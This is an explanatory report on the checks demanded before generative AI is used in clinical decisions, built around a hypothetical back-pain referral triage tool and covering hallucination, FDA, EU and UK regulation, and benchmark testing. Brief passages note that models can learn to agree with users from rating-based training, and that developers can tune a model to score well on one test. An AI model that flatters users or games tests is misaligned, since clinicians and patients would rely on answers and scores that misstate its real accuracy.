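# Human Supervision, Validation and Accountability Before Generative AI Is Used in Clinical Decisions, with Examples from Musculoskeletal Care

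## What generative AI tools do in clinics and why checks are demanded

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. Clinicians mostly use language models, which developers train on large amounts of text until they can interpret and produce language. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Clinicians now use these models to draft notes, explain conditions to patients, suggest diagnoses and sort referrals. Some of that work determines whether a patient gets the right care in time, so professional bodies, researchers and regulators debate what a clinic must have in place before it relies on such a tool. Their demands fall into three groups: supervision (someone checks the output), validation (evidence that the tool works before it is used) and accountability (someone answers for harm).

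The argument is easy to follow in musculoskeletal care, where everyday complaints are nearly always harmless but are occasionally emergencies. Physiotherapists, orthopaedic surgeons, rheumatologists, sports physicians and general practitioners (GPs) provide this care, which covers muscles, bones, joints and the spine.

AI is not new in orthopaedics. In *Is orthopaedics entering the age of generative AI?*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2025) distinguish older systems, which classify or predict, from newer ones, which create content. A surgeon could ask an older system whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a newer one to write a summary of an operation for the patient. Anyone can score the fracture answer because there is a right one, but a summary can be good or slightly wrong in many ways, and Oettl and colleagues note that judging such text often takes human experts.

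### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including medical text. It does this using learned tendencies rather than by looking up facts in a file. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers.

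When a physiotherapist types a question, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The most likely cause of this leg pain is", the token "sciatica" might get 50%, with thousands of others sharing the rest. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model recalculates from the longer text until the answer is complete.

In many products, the software draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always picking the most probable one. This is the main reason the same question can get different answers. An early difference grows because each later token depends on the ones before it. A small change in the wording of the question can also change the answer, as can a new version of the model behind the same product name. The same referral letter might be classed as urgent one day and routine the next, so a clinic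 learns little from one good result on a single case.

Most makers of clinical products build on a foundation model, usually from another company, rather than train a model from scratch. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025), written for British and Irish bowel surgeons, defines a foundation model as one that suits a wide range of uses with minimal additional training. The product maker adds instructions and often a search step that supplies the model with relevant documents. The maker may have little control over when the other company changes the underlying model.

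### Hallucination

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that its sources do not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and score models. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when the model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. According to the paper, they persist because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" would score better. The paper proposes that the makers of the leading tests change their scoring along these lines.

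Better scoring may not be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It adds that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree from the ratings used in later training. However, Kadavath and colleagues found larger models reasonably good at estimating their own chance of being right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The proof matters less to a clinic than it may seem to, because it gives no error rate for any particular job, and a clinic needs to know the rate on its own patients' letters.

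When a GP's letter about back pain does not mention the patient's bladder, a model summarising it might still write "no bladder or bowel symptoms", because so many letters about back pain contain that phrase. The GP may never have asked. A model can also omit something the letter does say, which is harder to spot than a hallucination like this one because nothing in the summary looks odd.

### What clinicians use the tools for

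The uses in musculoskeletal care run from clerical work to decisions about treatment.

| Use | What the tool produces | What an uncaught error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Note drafting | A record of the consultation, or a letter | Leave the next clinician with a wrong or missing fact |
| Patient leaflets | A plain-language account of a condition or operation | Mislead a patient about when to seek help |
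| Exercise programmes | Exercises with loads and a timetable | Overload a healing joint, or waste weeks |
| Referral triage | A proposed urgency | Put an emergency on a routine waiting list |
| Diagnosis | Possible causes and tests to tell them apart | Steer the clinician away from a serious cause |
| Treatment choice | A recommended treatment | Lead to the wrong operation or drug, or to none |

The order is approximate. A drafted note that omits the words "numb since Saturday" can do as much damage as a bad triage decision, because the next clinician will rely on it. The lower rows describe real uses. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) principles in action*, guidance from the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, the profession's body in the UK, reports that some services already use AI to triage, assess and advise patients.

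How many clinicians use such tools depends on what a survey counts. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% used AI for at least one of 17 purposes, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. These figures cover all AI, not only generative tools. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. In Ireland, the consultancy EY (2026) and the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland found that 58% of physicians used AI, mainly generative tools.

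GPs write many of the referrals that musculoskeletal services receive. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 UK GPs, 25% of whom used generative AI at work. Of those users, 27% used it for suggesting diagnoses, 24% for treatment options and 24% for referrals. Only 3% said their employer had forbidden the tools, and 95% reported no professional training in them.

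The figures for physiotherapists are older and come from people who chose to respond. Deodato, Sabot and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists*, received responses in 2024 from 415 of 2,773 members of an Italian association, most of them in musculoskeletal work. A third had used a chatbot in practice, most often to find ways of treating a patient's problem. Clancy, Pletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation*, surveyed US rehabilitation staff in spring 2025 and found that 110 of 264 used generative AI, including 32 of 79 physical therapists. Their summary describes the use as mainly administrative, but in their tally of free-text answers, 80 users described help with patient care, most often treatment planning, and 75 described administrative help. Given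 how fast use grew among US doctors, both surveys probably understate use in late 2026.

### A tool that reads back-pain referrals

At a hypothetical physiotherapy service, a senior physiotherapist triages several hundred back-pain referrals a month, reading every letter to decide how soon each patient needs an appointment and with whom. A company offers the service a language model that processes the letters and proposes whether to class each as emergency, urgent or routine. Using it would give the senior physiotherapist hours more each week to treat patients.

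Most of the letters describe ordinary back pain. To find the few that involve something else, clinicians look for red flags, which are warning signs that a common complaint may have a serious cause such as cancer, infection, fracture or compressed nerves. In someone with new back pain, red flags include a past cancer, a fever and new weakness in the legs. A red flag is a reason to look further, but most patients who have one turn out to have nothing dangerous. A program that simply searched the letters for alarming words would therefore send the urgent clinic more patients than it could handle.

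Back-pain services worry most about cauda equina syndrome, an emergency in which the nerves running from the lower end of the spinal cord to the legs, bladder, bowel and genitals are compressed. The cause is usually a large slipped disc, but can also be a tumour, an infection or a fracture. The patient may notice numbness around the genitals and anus, trouble passing urine or sensing a full bladder, loss of bowel control, changes in sexual function, or pain and weakness in both legs. The condition is rare but needs an urgent scan and, in most confirmed cases, urgent surgery to relieve the pressure, because compressed nerves lose function and may not regain it. Routine waiting lists run to weeks or months, and a patient who waits too long can be left with incontinence, sexual problems or weak legs for life.

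The main risk here is under-triage, which means rating an urgent case as less urgent than it is. This can easily happen because the letters may be incomplete or unclear: patients feel embarrassed and mention numbness late or vaguely, GPs abbreviate, and symptoms can begin after the GP has sent the letter. A physiotherapist who finds a letter unclear can telephone the patient, whereas the tool has only the text.

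The information the service needs depends first on the tool's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the tool is for, who uses it and on which patients. Regulation and testing both start from that statement. If a physiotherapist checks each proposal before anyone books an appointment, this is called clinician review, or "human in the loop". The tool is autonomous if its output leads to bookings without a clinician checking the case first. The service could also begin with silent deployment (or shadow deployment), in which it runs the tool on live letters, hides the output from triage staff, and then compares the tool's decisions with theirs.

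Sensitivity and specificity would summarise the comparison. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that a test detects. If ten letters describe an emergency and the tool marks nine of them, its sensitivity for emergencies is 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test correctly clears. A tool that called every letter an emergency would be useless because it would have zero specificity, despite its perfect sensitivity. Both measures can change over time if the model, the patients or the way of working changes. This change in accuracy is called performance drift.

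### Supervision, validation and accountability

Human supervision, validation and accountability are separate demands, and any one can be unmet when the other two are met, though people often confuse them. Having a human in the loop does not show that a tool works, and someone must still be accountable for a tool that has been validated.

Supervising a tool does not replace validating it before use. Suppose a physiotherapist confirms every proposal a tool makes but works from its summary of the GP's letter. If the summary leaves out the GP's line about numbness, the physiotherapist may confirm a proposal of "routine" in good faith, and reading the summary more carefully would not reveal the omission. Comparing a few hundred summaries with the original letters beforehand would show how often lines go missing. Even with the letter open, a reviewer may fall into automation bias, the tendency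 to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Suppose the service did test the tool, on 2,000 typed letters from local GPs, and it caught every emergency. Then an out-of-hours clinic starts sending abbreviated notes, and the tool rates "diff PU since Sat" (difficulty passing urine since Saturday) as routine. Validation means evidence that a tool does what its intended use requires, on patients and in settings like those where it will be used. The test result was correct for the GP letters, but it didn't validate the tool for this clinic's notes, which were written differently. Someone reading the note that morning could still have caught the error.

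Making the service's clinical lead accountable for every missed emergency gives the lead a strong reason to insist on testing and review beforehand, and lets an injured patient know whom to hold to account afterwards. It does not restore the patient's lost bladder control. If nobody is accountable, the maker can blame the reviewer after a missed case, the reviewer can blame the test, and nobody has a duty to tell the patient what happened or switch the tool off.

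In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of doctors said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Respondents also ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory measures. Rehabilitation staff seem more willing to accept responsibility for a tool's output than to disclose that they used it. Among users surveyed by Clancy and colleagues, 92% held themselves fully responsible for the output's accuracy, but under 15% always disclosed their use of the tool.

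### From a 2023 viewpoint to the statements of 2026

*Pros and Cons of Using Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Musculoskeletal Rehabilitation Management* (Rossettini, Cook and colleagues, 2023), a short opinion article, made an early, organised case for checks in musculoskeletal care. It imagines a clinician who asks a chatbot for help with a patient who has neck pain and no doctor's referral. The chatbot could list red flags, questions and tests, but it could also give outdated or wrong advice, and it would have little information about the patient. The article reports no data, and parts of it are out of date because it describes a version of ChatGPT whose training text stopped in 2021.

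Its recommended actions have lasted better. For clinical practice, Rossettini and colleagues asked for:

- testing of chatbots for accuracy, reliability, security and privacy;
- policies from professional and scientific societies on the limits of use and on who is responsible if a case goes to court;
- training for clinicians, and education for patients about benefits and risks;
- a culture that treats the chatbot as a support and keeps the clinician's judgement central;
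- a clear account of which tasks clinicians may delegate, with continued attention to their human skills.

They wanted universities to set rules on permitted use and to hold oral and practical examinations alongside essays. They proposed that researchers compare chatbots with people on clinical tasks, survey clinicians, and track whether clinicians' skills decline over time. The clinical list includes testing, responsibility and human judgement as separate items, with no order among them and no threshold for any.

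Some of this later happened. Rossettini and Cook co-wrote the Italian survey. The 2024 conference of IFOMPT, the international federation for specialist musculoskeletal physiotherapists, led to a discussion document called *Generative Conversations in Physiotherapy*. It repeated the worries about over-reliance and liability, and also raised the high energy demands of generative AI. The April 2025 version was an open draft that acknowledged that it contained "unsubstantiated claims".

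By 2026, professional bodies were using firmer language. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Use of artificial intelligence in physiotherapy* (2026) makes all three demands: a registered physiotherapist must oversee any AI, must use it only for its validated purpose, and remains professionally responsible for the care. The association's *AI in healthcare* states that even approval by the national device regulator does not relieve members of judging a tool for themselves. A physiotherapist can check a single output but cannot run a study on a thousand letters, so the evidence for judging a tool has to come from its maker or the employer.

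Regulators have moved more cautiously. The College of Physiotherapists of Manitoba's *Guideline for Physiotherapists on the Implementation of AI in Clinical Practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is too little evidence on AI in physiotherapy to guide a standard of practice, and refers members to AI experts for advice on particular tools. In the UK, the Professional Standards Authority, ten regulators and 28 practitioner registers issued a *Joint Statement of Intent* in September 2026 that promises shared principles on professionals' use of AI. In October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (2026).

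That same month experts met in Taipei to work on principles for the whole profession. The world bodies for doctors, dentists and pharmacists had already published theirs, according to World Physiotherapy's *Global Summit on AI in Physiotherapy marks milestone*. The eight resulting principles, in World Physiotherapy's *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy*, cover accountability, transparency and governance, among other things. The organisation says they neither endorse nor require the adoption of AI. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy has 46 principles, including formal risk assessment before use and a clear route to human review, and leaves readers to decide which apply. A service that is offered a referral tool still has to decide for itself how much checking the tool needs.

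## Deciding how much checking a particular use needs

Before a service can decide how much checking a tool needs, someone has to write down what the tool will do. Makers often describe the intended use broadly, and "supports clinicians in triage" could cover many different tasks. The back-pain service needs a more specific statement, for example that the tool reads typed letters from local GPs about adults with back pain and proposes emergency, urgent or routine, and that a physiotherapist who has the letter open accepts or changes each proposal before anyone books an appointment. The statement should also name what the tool is not for, such as letters about children or the abbreviated notes of an out-of-hours clinic.

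Small changes to that statement change the risk a great deal. For example, if proposals go straight to the booking system at weekends, the tool is autonomous two days a week. The statement also has to match what staff will do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to consider realistic outputs and the clinical context as well as their claims for a product.

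The service should also ask whether the job needs generative AI. The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, relays three questions that US regulators want makers to consider when a non-generative alternative exists: whether generative AI would raise the device's risk class, whether it could misinform people, and whether it suits the intended use. For example, a non-generative classifier that can only output one of three labels might misread a letter, but it cannot add an invented statement such as "no bladder symptoms" to a summary.

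### One model, two jobs

Suppose the service uses the same language model to write a leaflet on exercises for knee arthritis and to sort back-pain referrals. A physiotherapist reads the leaflet once, corrects it and prints 500 copies, so ten minutes of checking covers every patient who receives one. A missed error would probably result in a sore knee, and any colleague who reads the leaflet later may notice the mistake.

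For triage, the model produces a new output for every letter, so checking one output is little assurance that the next is right. A tool might sort 300 letters a month, one of which describes an emergency, and under-triage one emergency in ten. If nobody catches its mistakes, about once every ten months a patient with compressed nerves will wait for a routine appointment and could be left incontinent for life. The tool's accuracy would still be 99.97% if it sorted the other 2,999 letters from those ten months correctly.

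Both jobs use the same model, so a statement that a model is "safe for healthcare" is not enough to decide how much checking a service needs.

### The two axes in the FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that offers a way to describe such differences. It sets no requirements for device makers. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether existing law would permit the approaches in it.

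The scheme places each function of a product on two axes. The first is the activity, meaning how independently the function directs or takes action. It has four levels, which for the referral tool would look like this:

- Non-directive information: the tool lists the symptoms that the letter mentions.
- Action-directing information: the tool proposes "emergency".
- Supervised action: the tool prepares an urgent booking, which goes out once a physiotherapist approves it.
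- Full autonomy: the tool books the appointment itself.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, and neither alone is enough to judge it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, summarizes the agency's examples. Software that only supplies information is low risk when it suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy, but high risk when it advises on an insulin dose or on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

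The levels of activity have no sharp boundaries, as FDA acknowledges. According to Hall Render, the agency notes that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The same reasoning would apply to a referral tool that prints "for information only" beside the word "routine". Even a plain list of symptoms can direct action if the software moves referral letters with longer lists to the top of the queue.

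How much checking a tool needs also depends on who uses it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, since patients may be less able to judge an output. The agency raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in a specialist's field. A senior spinal physiotherapist might see at once that "routine" is the wrong priority for a patient with new numbness in the saddle area, but a new graduate covering the triage desk might not. Conversations complicate the decision further because a chat that begins with general facts about sciatica can end with advice to stay at home.

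FDA is also considering harm from errors in both directions. A tool that sends too few people for urgent care delays treatment, while one that sends too many causes anxiety, uses up resources and reduces trust. In back pain, sending too many can also delay treatment. If the tool marks a third of letters as emergencies, a patient with cauda equina syndrome waits behind a hundred patients without it.

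The axes do not measure how often the tool is wrong. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The consequence axis covers severity. The activity axis covers part of the probability, since supervision gives someone a chance to catch an error, but a tool that misses one emergency in ten would be placed at the same point as one that misses one in a thousand. This is reasonable for a service that has not yet tested anything, because it needs to decide how much evidence to demand before it knows the error rate.

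### Five musculoskeletal uses on the grid

FDA's examples come mostly from general medicine, so the placements below are a judgement about how its scheme would apply to musculoskeletal care.

| Use | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output | Reason to place it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on knee exercises, edited by a physiotherapist | Non-directive information | Limited | Some leaflets tell readers when to go to hospital |
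| Draft note of a consultation | Non-directive information | Moderate | The next clinician may act on a symptom the note omits |
| App that raises a patient's exercise loads after a shoulder tendon repair | Full autonomy | Moderate | The patient decides whether to lift the weight |
| Back-pain referral triage, with a physiotherapist confirming each proposal | Action-directing information | Severe | A reviewer who always agrees adds little protection |
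| Advice to a surgeon on whether to operate on a torn knee cartilage | Action-directing information | Serious | The surgeon examines the patient and has weeks to reconsider |

How much checking a leaflet needs depends on its contents. A back-pain leaflet usually warns readers which symptoms of cauda equina syndrome need emergency help. Readers act on this warning, so the consequence is severe if the model writes it and omits trouble passing urine. The service can avoid this by having a clinician write the warning as a fixed paragraph and using the model only for the rest of the leaflet, which remains low-risk.

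People could reasonably disagree about how to classify the exercise app. Some would see it as an adviser and call its output action-directing, because the patient still has to do the exercises. A physiotherapist might answer that the exercise programme is the treatment, so the app treats patients without a clinician. The second view seems stronger soon after surgery, when the patient cannot tell whether the tendon is ready for a four-kilogram weight. The classification matters less for an ordinary stiff shoulder, where a bad week means some soreness.

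In the running case, people are more likely to disagree about consequences. The service should rate the tool by the worst outcome that could plausibly follow from a wrong label, because triage exists to prevent such outcomes. A manager might want to rate it by its typical error, such as a patient with sciatica waiting two extra weeks, since most back pain gets better whichever queue the patient is in. The rest of the pathway can change the worst outcome. If a clinician telephones every patient within two days of referral and asks about bladder symptoms, a wrong "routine" label would cause a delay of two days at most. That could still be too long for some patients, but it is far better than three months.

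The triage tool's activity rating depends on the physiotherapist actually reviewing each letter. If a service allows only eight seconds per letter, the tool is autonomous in practice, whatever its stated intended use.

### What the paper leaves open, and what commenters wanted

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, identifies three gaps. FDA does not explain which generative functions count as devices. It suggests that requirements for benchmarking, clinical confirmation and later monitoring could increase with risk, but does not set them for each part of the grid. It also does not connect the grid to the existing US device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Formal policy may take months or years. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion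 paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

More than 500 comments had arrived when RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, was published, and the report describes their advice as widely varied. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that other groups representing healthcare providers focused on responsibility and wanted developers to answer for a device's safety.

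The most detailed objections to the grid came from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but argues that FDA has not given makers or reviewers a consistent way to place a device on either. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, asked for objective criteria with worked examples. This request is hard to disagree with, because two people could easily place the shoulder app differently.

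The Chamber also warned against sharp boundaries between categories and wanted requirements to increase gradually. If a small change of description doubled the regulatory burden, makers would design products to avoid the stricter category instead of reducing the risk. For instance, a referral company might replace the word "emergency" with a red dot and call the result non-directive. Some boundaries are still needed, because a service eventually has to accept or reject a product. The Chamber did not want the grid to become a new, unofficial device classification.

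The Chamber's remaining objection was that FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because a patient uses it. It argued that FDA should look at the path from the output to a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. That argument fits a tool that helps a patient list questions for next week's appointment, but it fits less well when the output affects whether the appointment happens, because a patient with back pain who reads "this is likely to settle by itself" may never reach the reviewer.

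### A four-tier alternative

In a short comment article, Mohammad and colleagues propose that clinicians sort uses of language models into four tiers of low, moderate, high and critical risk. Each tier requires its own oversight, validation and governance, with clinical supervision and regulatory scrutiny increasing at each tier. They argue that the professions should regulate themselves early, alongside the law, and support this with continuing quality management and training.

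A single ladder is easier for a clinic to use than the FDA scheme. Staff can remember that triage is "high" and a leaflet is "low", and can attach a rule to each word. But one word doesn't show why a use got its rating. The referral tool and the shoulder app might both be rated "high", the first because an error could be catastrophic and the second because nobody checks each output. The referral tool needs strong evidence on rare emergencies, while the app might only need a physiotherapist to approve each increase in load.

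A service could use the grid to identify why a use needs checking and the tiers to decide how much checking to require. One possible set of rules would require a colleague's read-through at the low tier, regular audits of a sample at the moderate tier, and both testing on local cases before use and clinician review of every output at the high tier. For the critical tier, which would include autonomous triage, the service might refuse any product that a regulator had not authorised for that exact purpose. The back-pain tool would fall in the high tier if a clinician reviewed every output, but in the critical tier if it booked appointments on its own.

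### When the law treats a tool as a medical device

Legal requirements do not depend on a service's own rating, and they could differ for the same referral tool in the US, the EU and the UK.

#### United States

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
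- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers, among other things, whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it. The August 2026 discussion paper did not change that policy.

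The referral tool might be excluded from device regulation if it quotes the lines that led to each proposal and the physiotherapist can compare them with the letter. If it prints "routine" with no reasons, or books appointments itself, the maker's case for exclusion is weak. The shoulder app gives its recommendations to patients, so this exclusion does not cover it. Draft notes can fall outside device law as record-keeping, but a tool that adds "suggest MRI of the lumbar spine" to a note does more than keep records. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies to look again at documentation tools that also generate clinical content.

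The exclusion depends mainly on whether a professional can check the reasoning, and much less on what happens if nobody does. A tool can therefore fall in the severe part of the grid and still not count as a device. For a US clinic, "FDA does not regulate this product" means that no regulator has examined the evidence, so the clinic has more checking to do.

Few generative products have been through FDA review. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices but none with generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, pointing to UpDoc, a tool for following up patients between visits that FDA cleared in December 2025 with a language model under clinician supervision. They may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The lawyer Suzanne Levy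 Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data on certain devices, some of them generative, without prior authorisation.

#### European Union

EU device law has no equivalent exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

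A literal reading of Rule 11 could put the referral tool in Class III, because nerve damage from cauda equina syndrome may be irreversible. The EU's official guidance is less strict. It uses a table adapted from one that an international forum of device regulators published in 2014. That table also has two axes, the seriousness of the patient's situation and the importance of the software's output to the decision, and the EU version links them to device classes, a connection that FDA left open. The guidance treats triage as guiding the next step in care rather than making the diagnosis, so on that reading a tool for sorting possible emergencies would be Class IIb. In either class, an independent assessor known as a notified body has to examine the product before sale.

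The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI. A medical device counts as high-risk if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and must be assessed by a notified body, so the referral tool would qualify. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the back-pain service, this would mean a reviewer who can see the whole letter, change the urgency without asking permission, and switch the tool off if it starts to malfunction.

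Those duties do not yet bind makers of AI medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on August 2, 2027, but an amending package proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 moves the date to August 2, 2028. The Act separately lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, and the package moves the start date for those from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A maker could argue that a queue of GP letters is not emergency triage, but an injured patient's lawyer could point out that one of the tool's three labels is "emergency". In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to device law that would put much medical software in a lower class and stop the high-risk duties from applying directly to devices. A service buying a tool in the EU should ask the maker which timetable and class it is working to, and can write the substance of Article 14 into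 the contract now.

#### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, also starts from the maker's purpose. In a 2023 statement on language models, it said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model built or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. The referral tool would fall into the second group.

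Medical device status can involve less outside checking in Great Britain than in the EU. Under the 2002 regulations, much decision-support software has qualified for Class I, where the maker itself declares that the product meets the rules. The MHRA has long planned to move more of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, and Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. A British service could therefore come across two similar triage tools, one examined by an outside assessor and the other only by its maker. The service should ask for the class and the certificate as well as the registration number.

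In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 also requires organisations that deploy health software to assess its clinical risks and involve a qualified clinical safety officer. Of the current rules, this comes closest to the exercise described above, because it applies to the particular clinic and its way of working. The government accepted the national commission's recommendations in October 2026. This will probably bring new rules for AI but does not itself change the law.

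### When a clinician uses a general chatbot

Much clinical use escapes all of this because it involves ordinary chatbots that no regulator has cleared for the purpose. Commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told the outlet that their use for health was among the more dangerous applications of generative AI.

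Suppose a physiotherapist pastes a GP's letter into a chatbot and types "How soon should I see this patient?" The chatbot's maker has made no claim about triage, so in most cases device law does not require the maker to prove anything. The physiotherapist has supplied the medical purpose. But the answer "within six weeks is fine" directs action and could have severe consequences, which puts it at the same level as the commercial referral tool. The risk is at least as high, and the evidence that would normally accompany a device at that level is missing. Nobody has defined which letters the chatbot can handle, tested it on them, or promised to tell the clinic when the model changes.

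A physiotherapist who asks a general chatbot a triage question does not usually breach device law, any more than they would by typing symptoms into a search engine. They still owe the patient competent care, whatever the source of the advice. Read strictly, the Australian Physiotherapy Association's rule that members use AI only for its validated purpose would exclude triage by general chatbot. Pasting a letter that identifies the patient into a consumer product can also breach confidentiality and data protection law, however good the answer is.

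The position changes again when a service turns one physiotherapist's shortcut into a system, for example when a manager writes a standard prompt, connects the chatbot to the referral inbox and has it sort every letter. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, once those duties apply. EU device law already sets conditions for hospitals and clinics that make devices for their own patients. They must justify, for example, that no equivalent product on the market would meet the need. The service could therefore take on a manufacturer's obligations without having a manufacturer's test data.

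A blanket ban is difficult to enforce when staff have the same chatbots on their phones, so the service could use the grid to write a more realistic rule. Under this rule, staff may ask an approved chatbot general questions, such as the usual recovery time after a hip replacement, and may have it draft leaflets that they then edit, but they may not enter patient details for either purpose. They also may not ask it how urgent a particular patient is, or whether that patient needs a scan or an operation. For those questions, the service needs a product with a stated intended use and evidence that the product works on letters like the service's own.

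## Testing a model on cases before patients are involved

The back-pain service can first test the tool without putting anyone at risk by running it on old referral letters from patients whose diagnoses the service already knows. If the tool does badly, the service has lost some staff time and can turn it down.

### The board exam idea and its critics

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes a possible two-stage approach to evaluating generative devices before sale. The maker would first benchmark the device outside the clinic, using a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, and then confirm its performance clinically. FDA calls this approach competency assessment and says that the training and evaluation of physicians inspired it. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a trade news report, likens the benchmarking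 stage to a doctor's board exam. The exam would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, communication, safety behaviour (such as recognising a danger and passing it to a person) and performance across different populations.

Nobody can test a language model on every letter a GP might write, so an exam uses a sample of cases, as exams for medical students do. For the pass mark, the FDA suggests comparing the model with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. The choice could decide whether a referral tool passes. If the median physiotherapist, reading only the letter, misses one emergency in 20, a tool that also misses one in 20 matches the median clinician but falls short of a panel that catches them all.

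Critics doubt that a good exam score predicts safe care. MedQA, one of the best-known medical benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, write that such benchmarks capture recall of facts more than usefulness in practice. An exam question supplies every fact needed to answer it, whereas a GP's letter may omit an essential one. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, since its training text may have included the questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that developers can also tune a model to one test at the expense of other tasks. Unlike a doctor who passes the exam, a model with the same score has not spent years treating patients under supervision.

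In a musculoskeletal rehabilitation study, *Tests of large language models' medical competence*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 200 questions from a Chinese exam for rehabilitation therapists. The models included ChatGPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. All ten passed, scoring between 78.5% and 93.5% against a pass mark of 60%. The best five then analysed two real cases, a slipped disc in the lower back and a compressed nerve in the neck. Senior clinicians gave these models high marks for understanding the case, but lower marks for the safety of the treatment plan and how well it followed guidelines. The treatment plan is the part of the work that directly affects the patient, though two cases are too few to estimate how often a plan would be unsafe.

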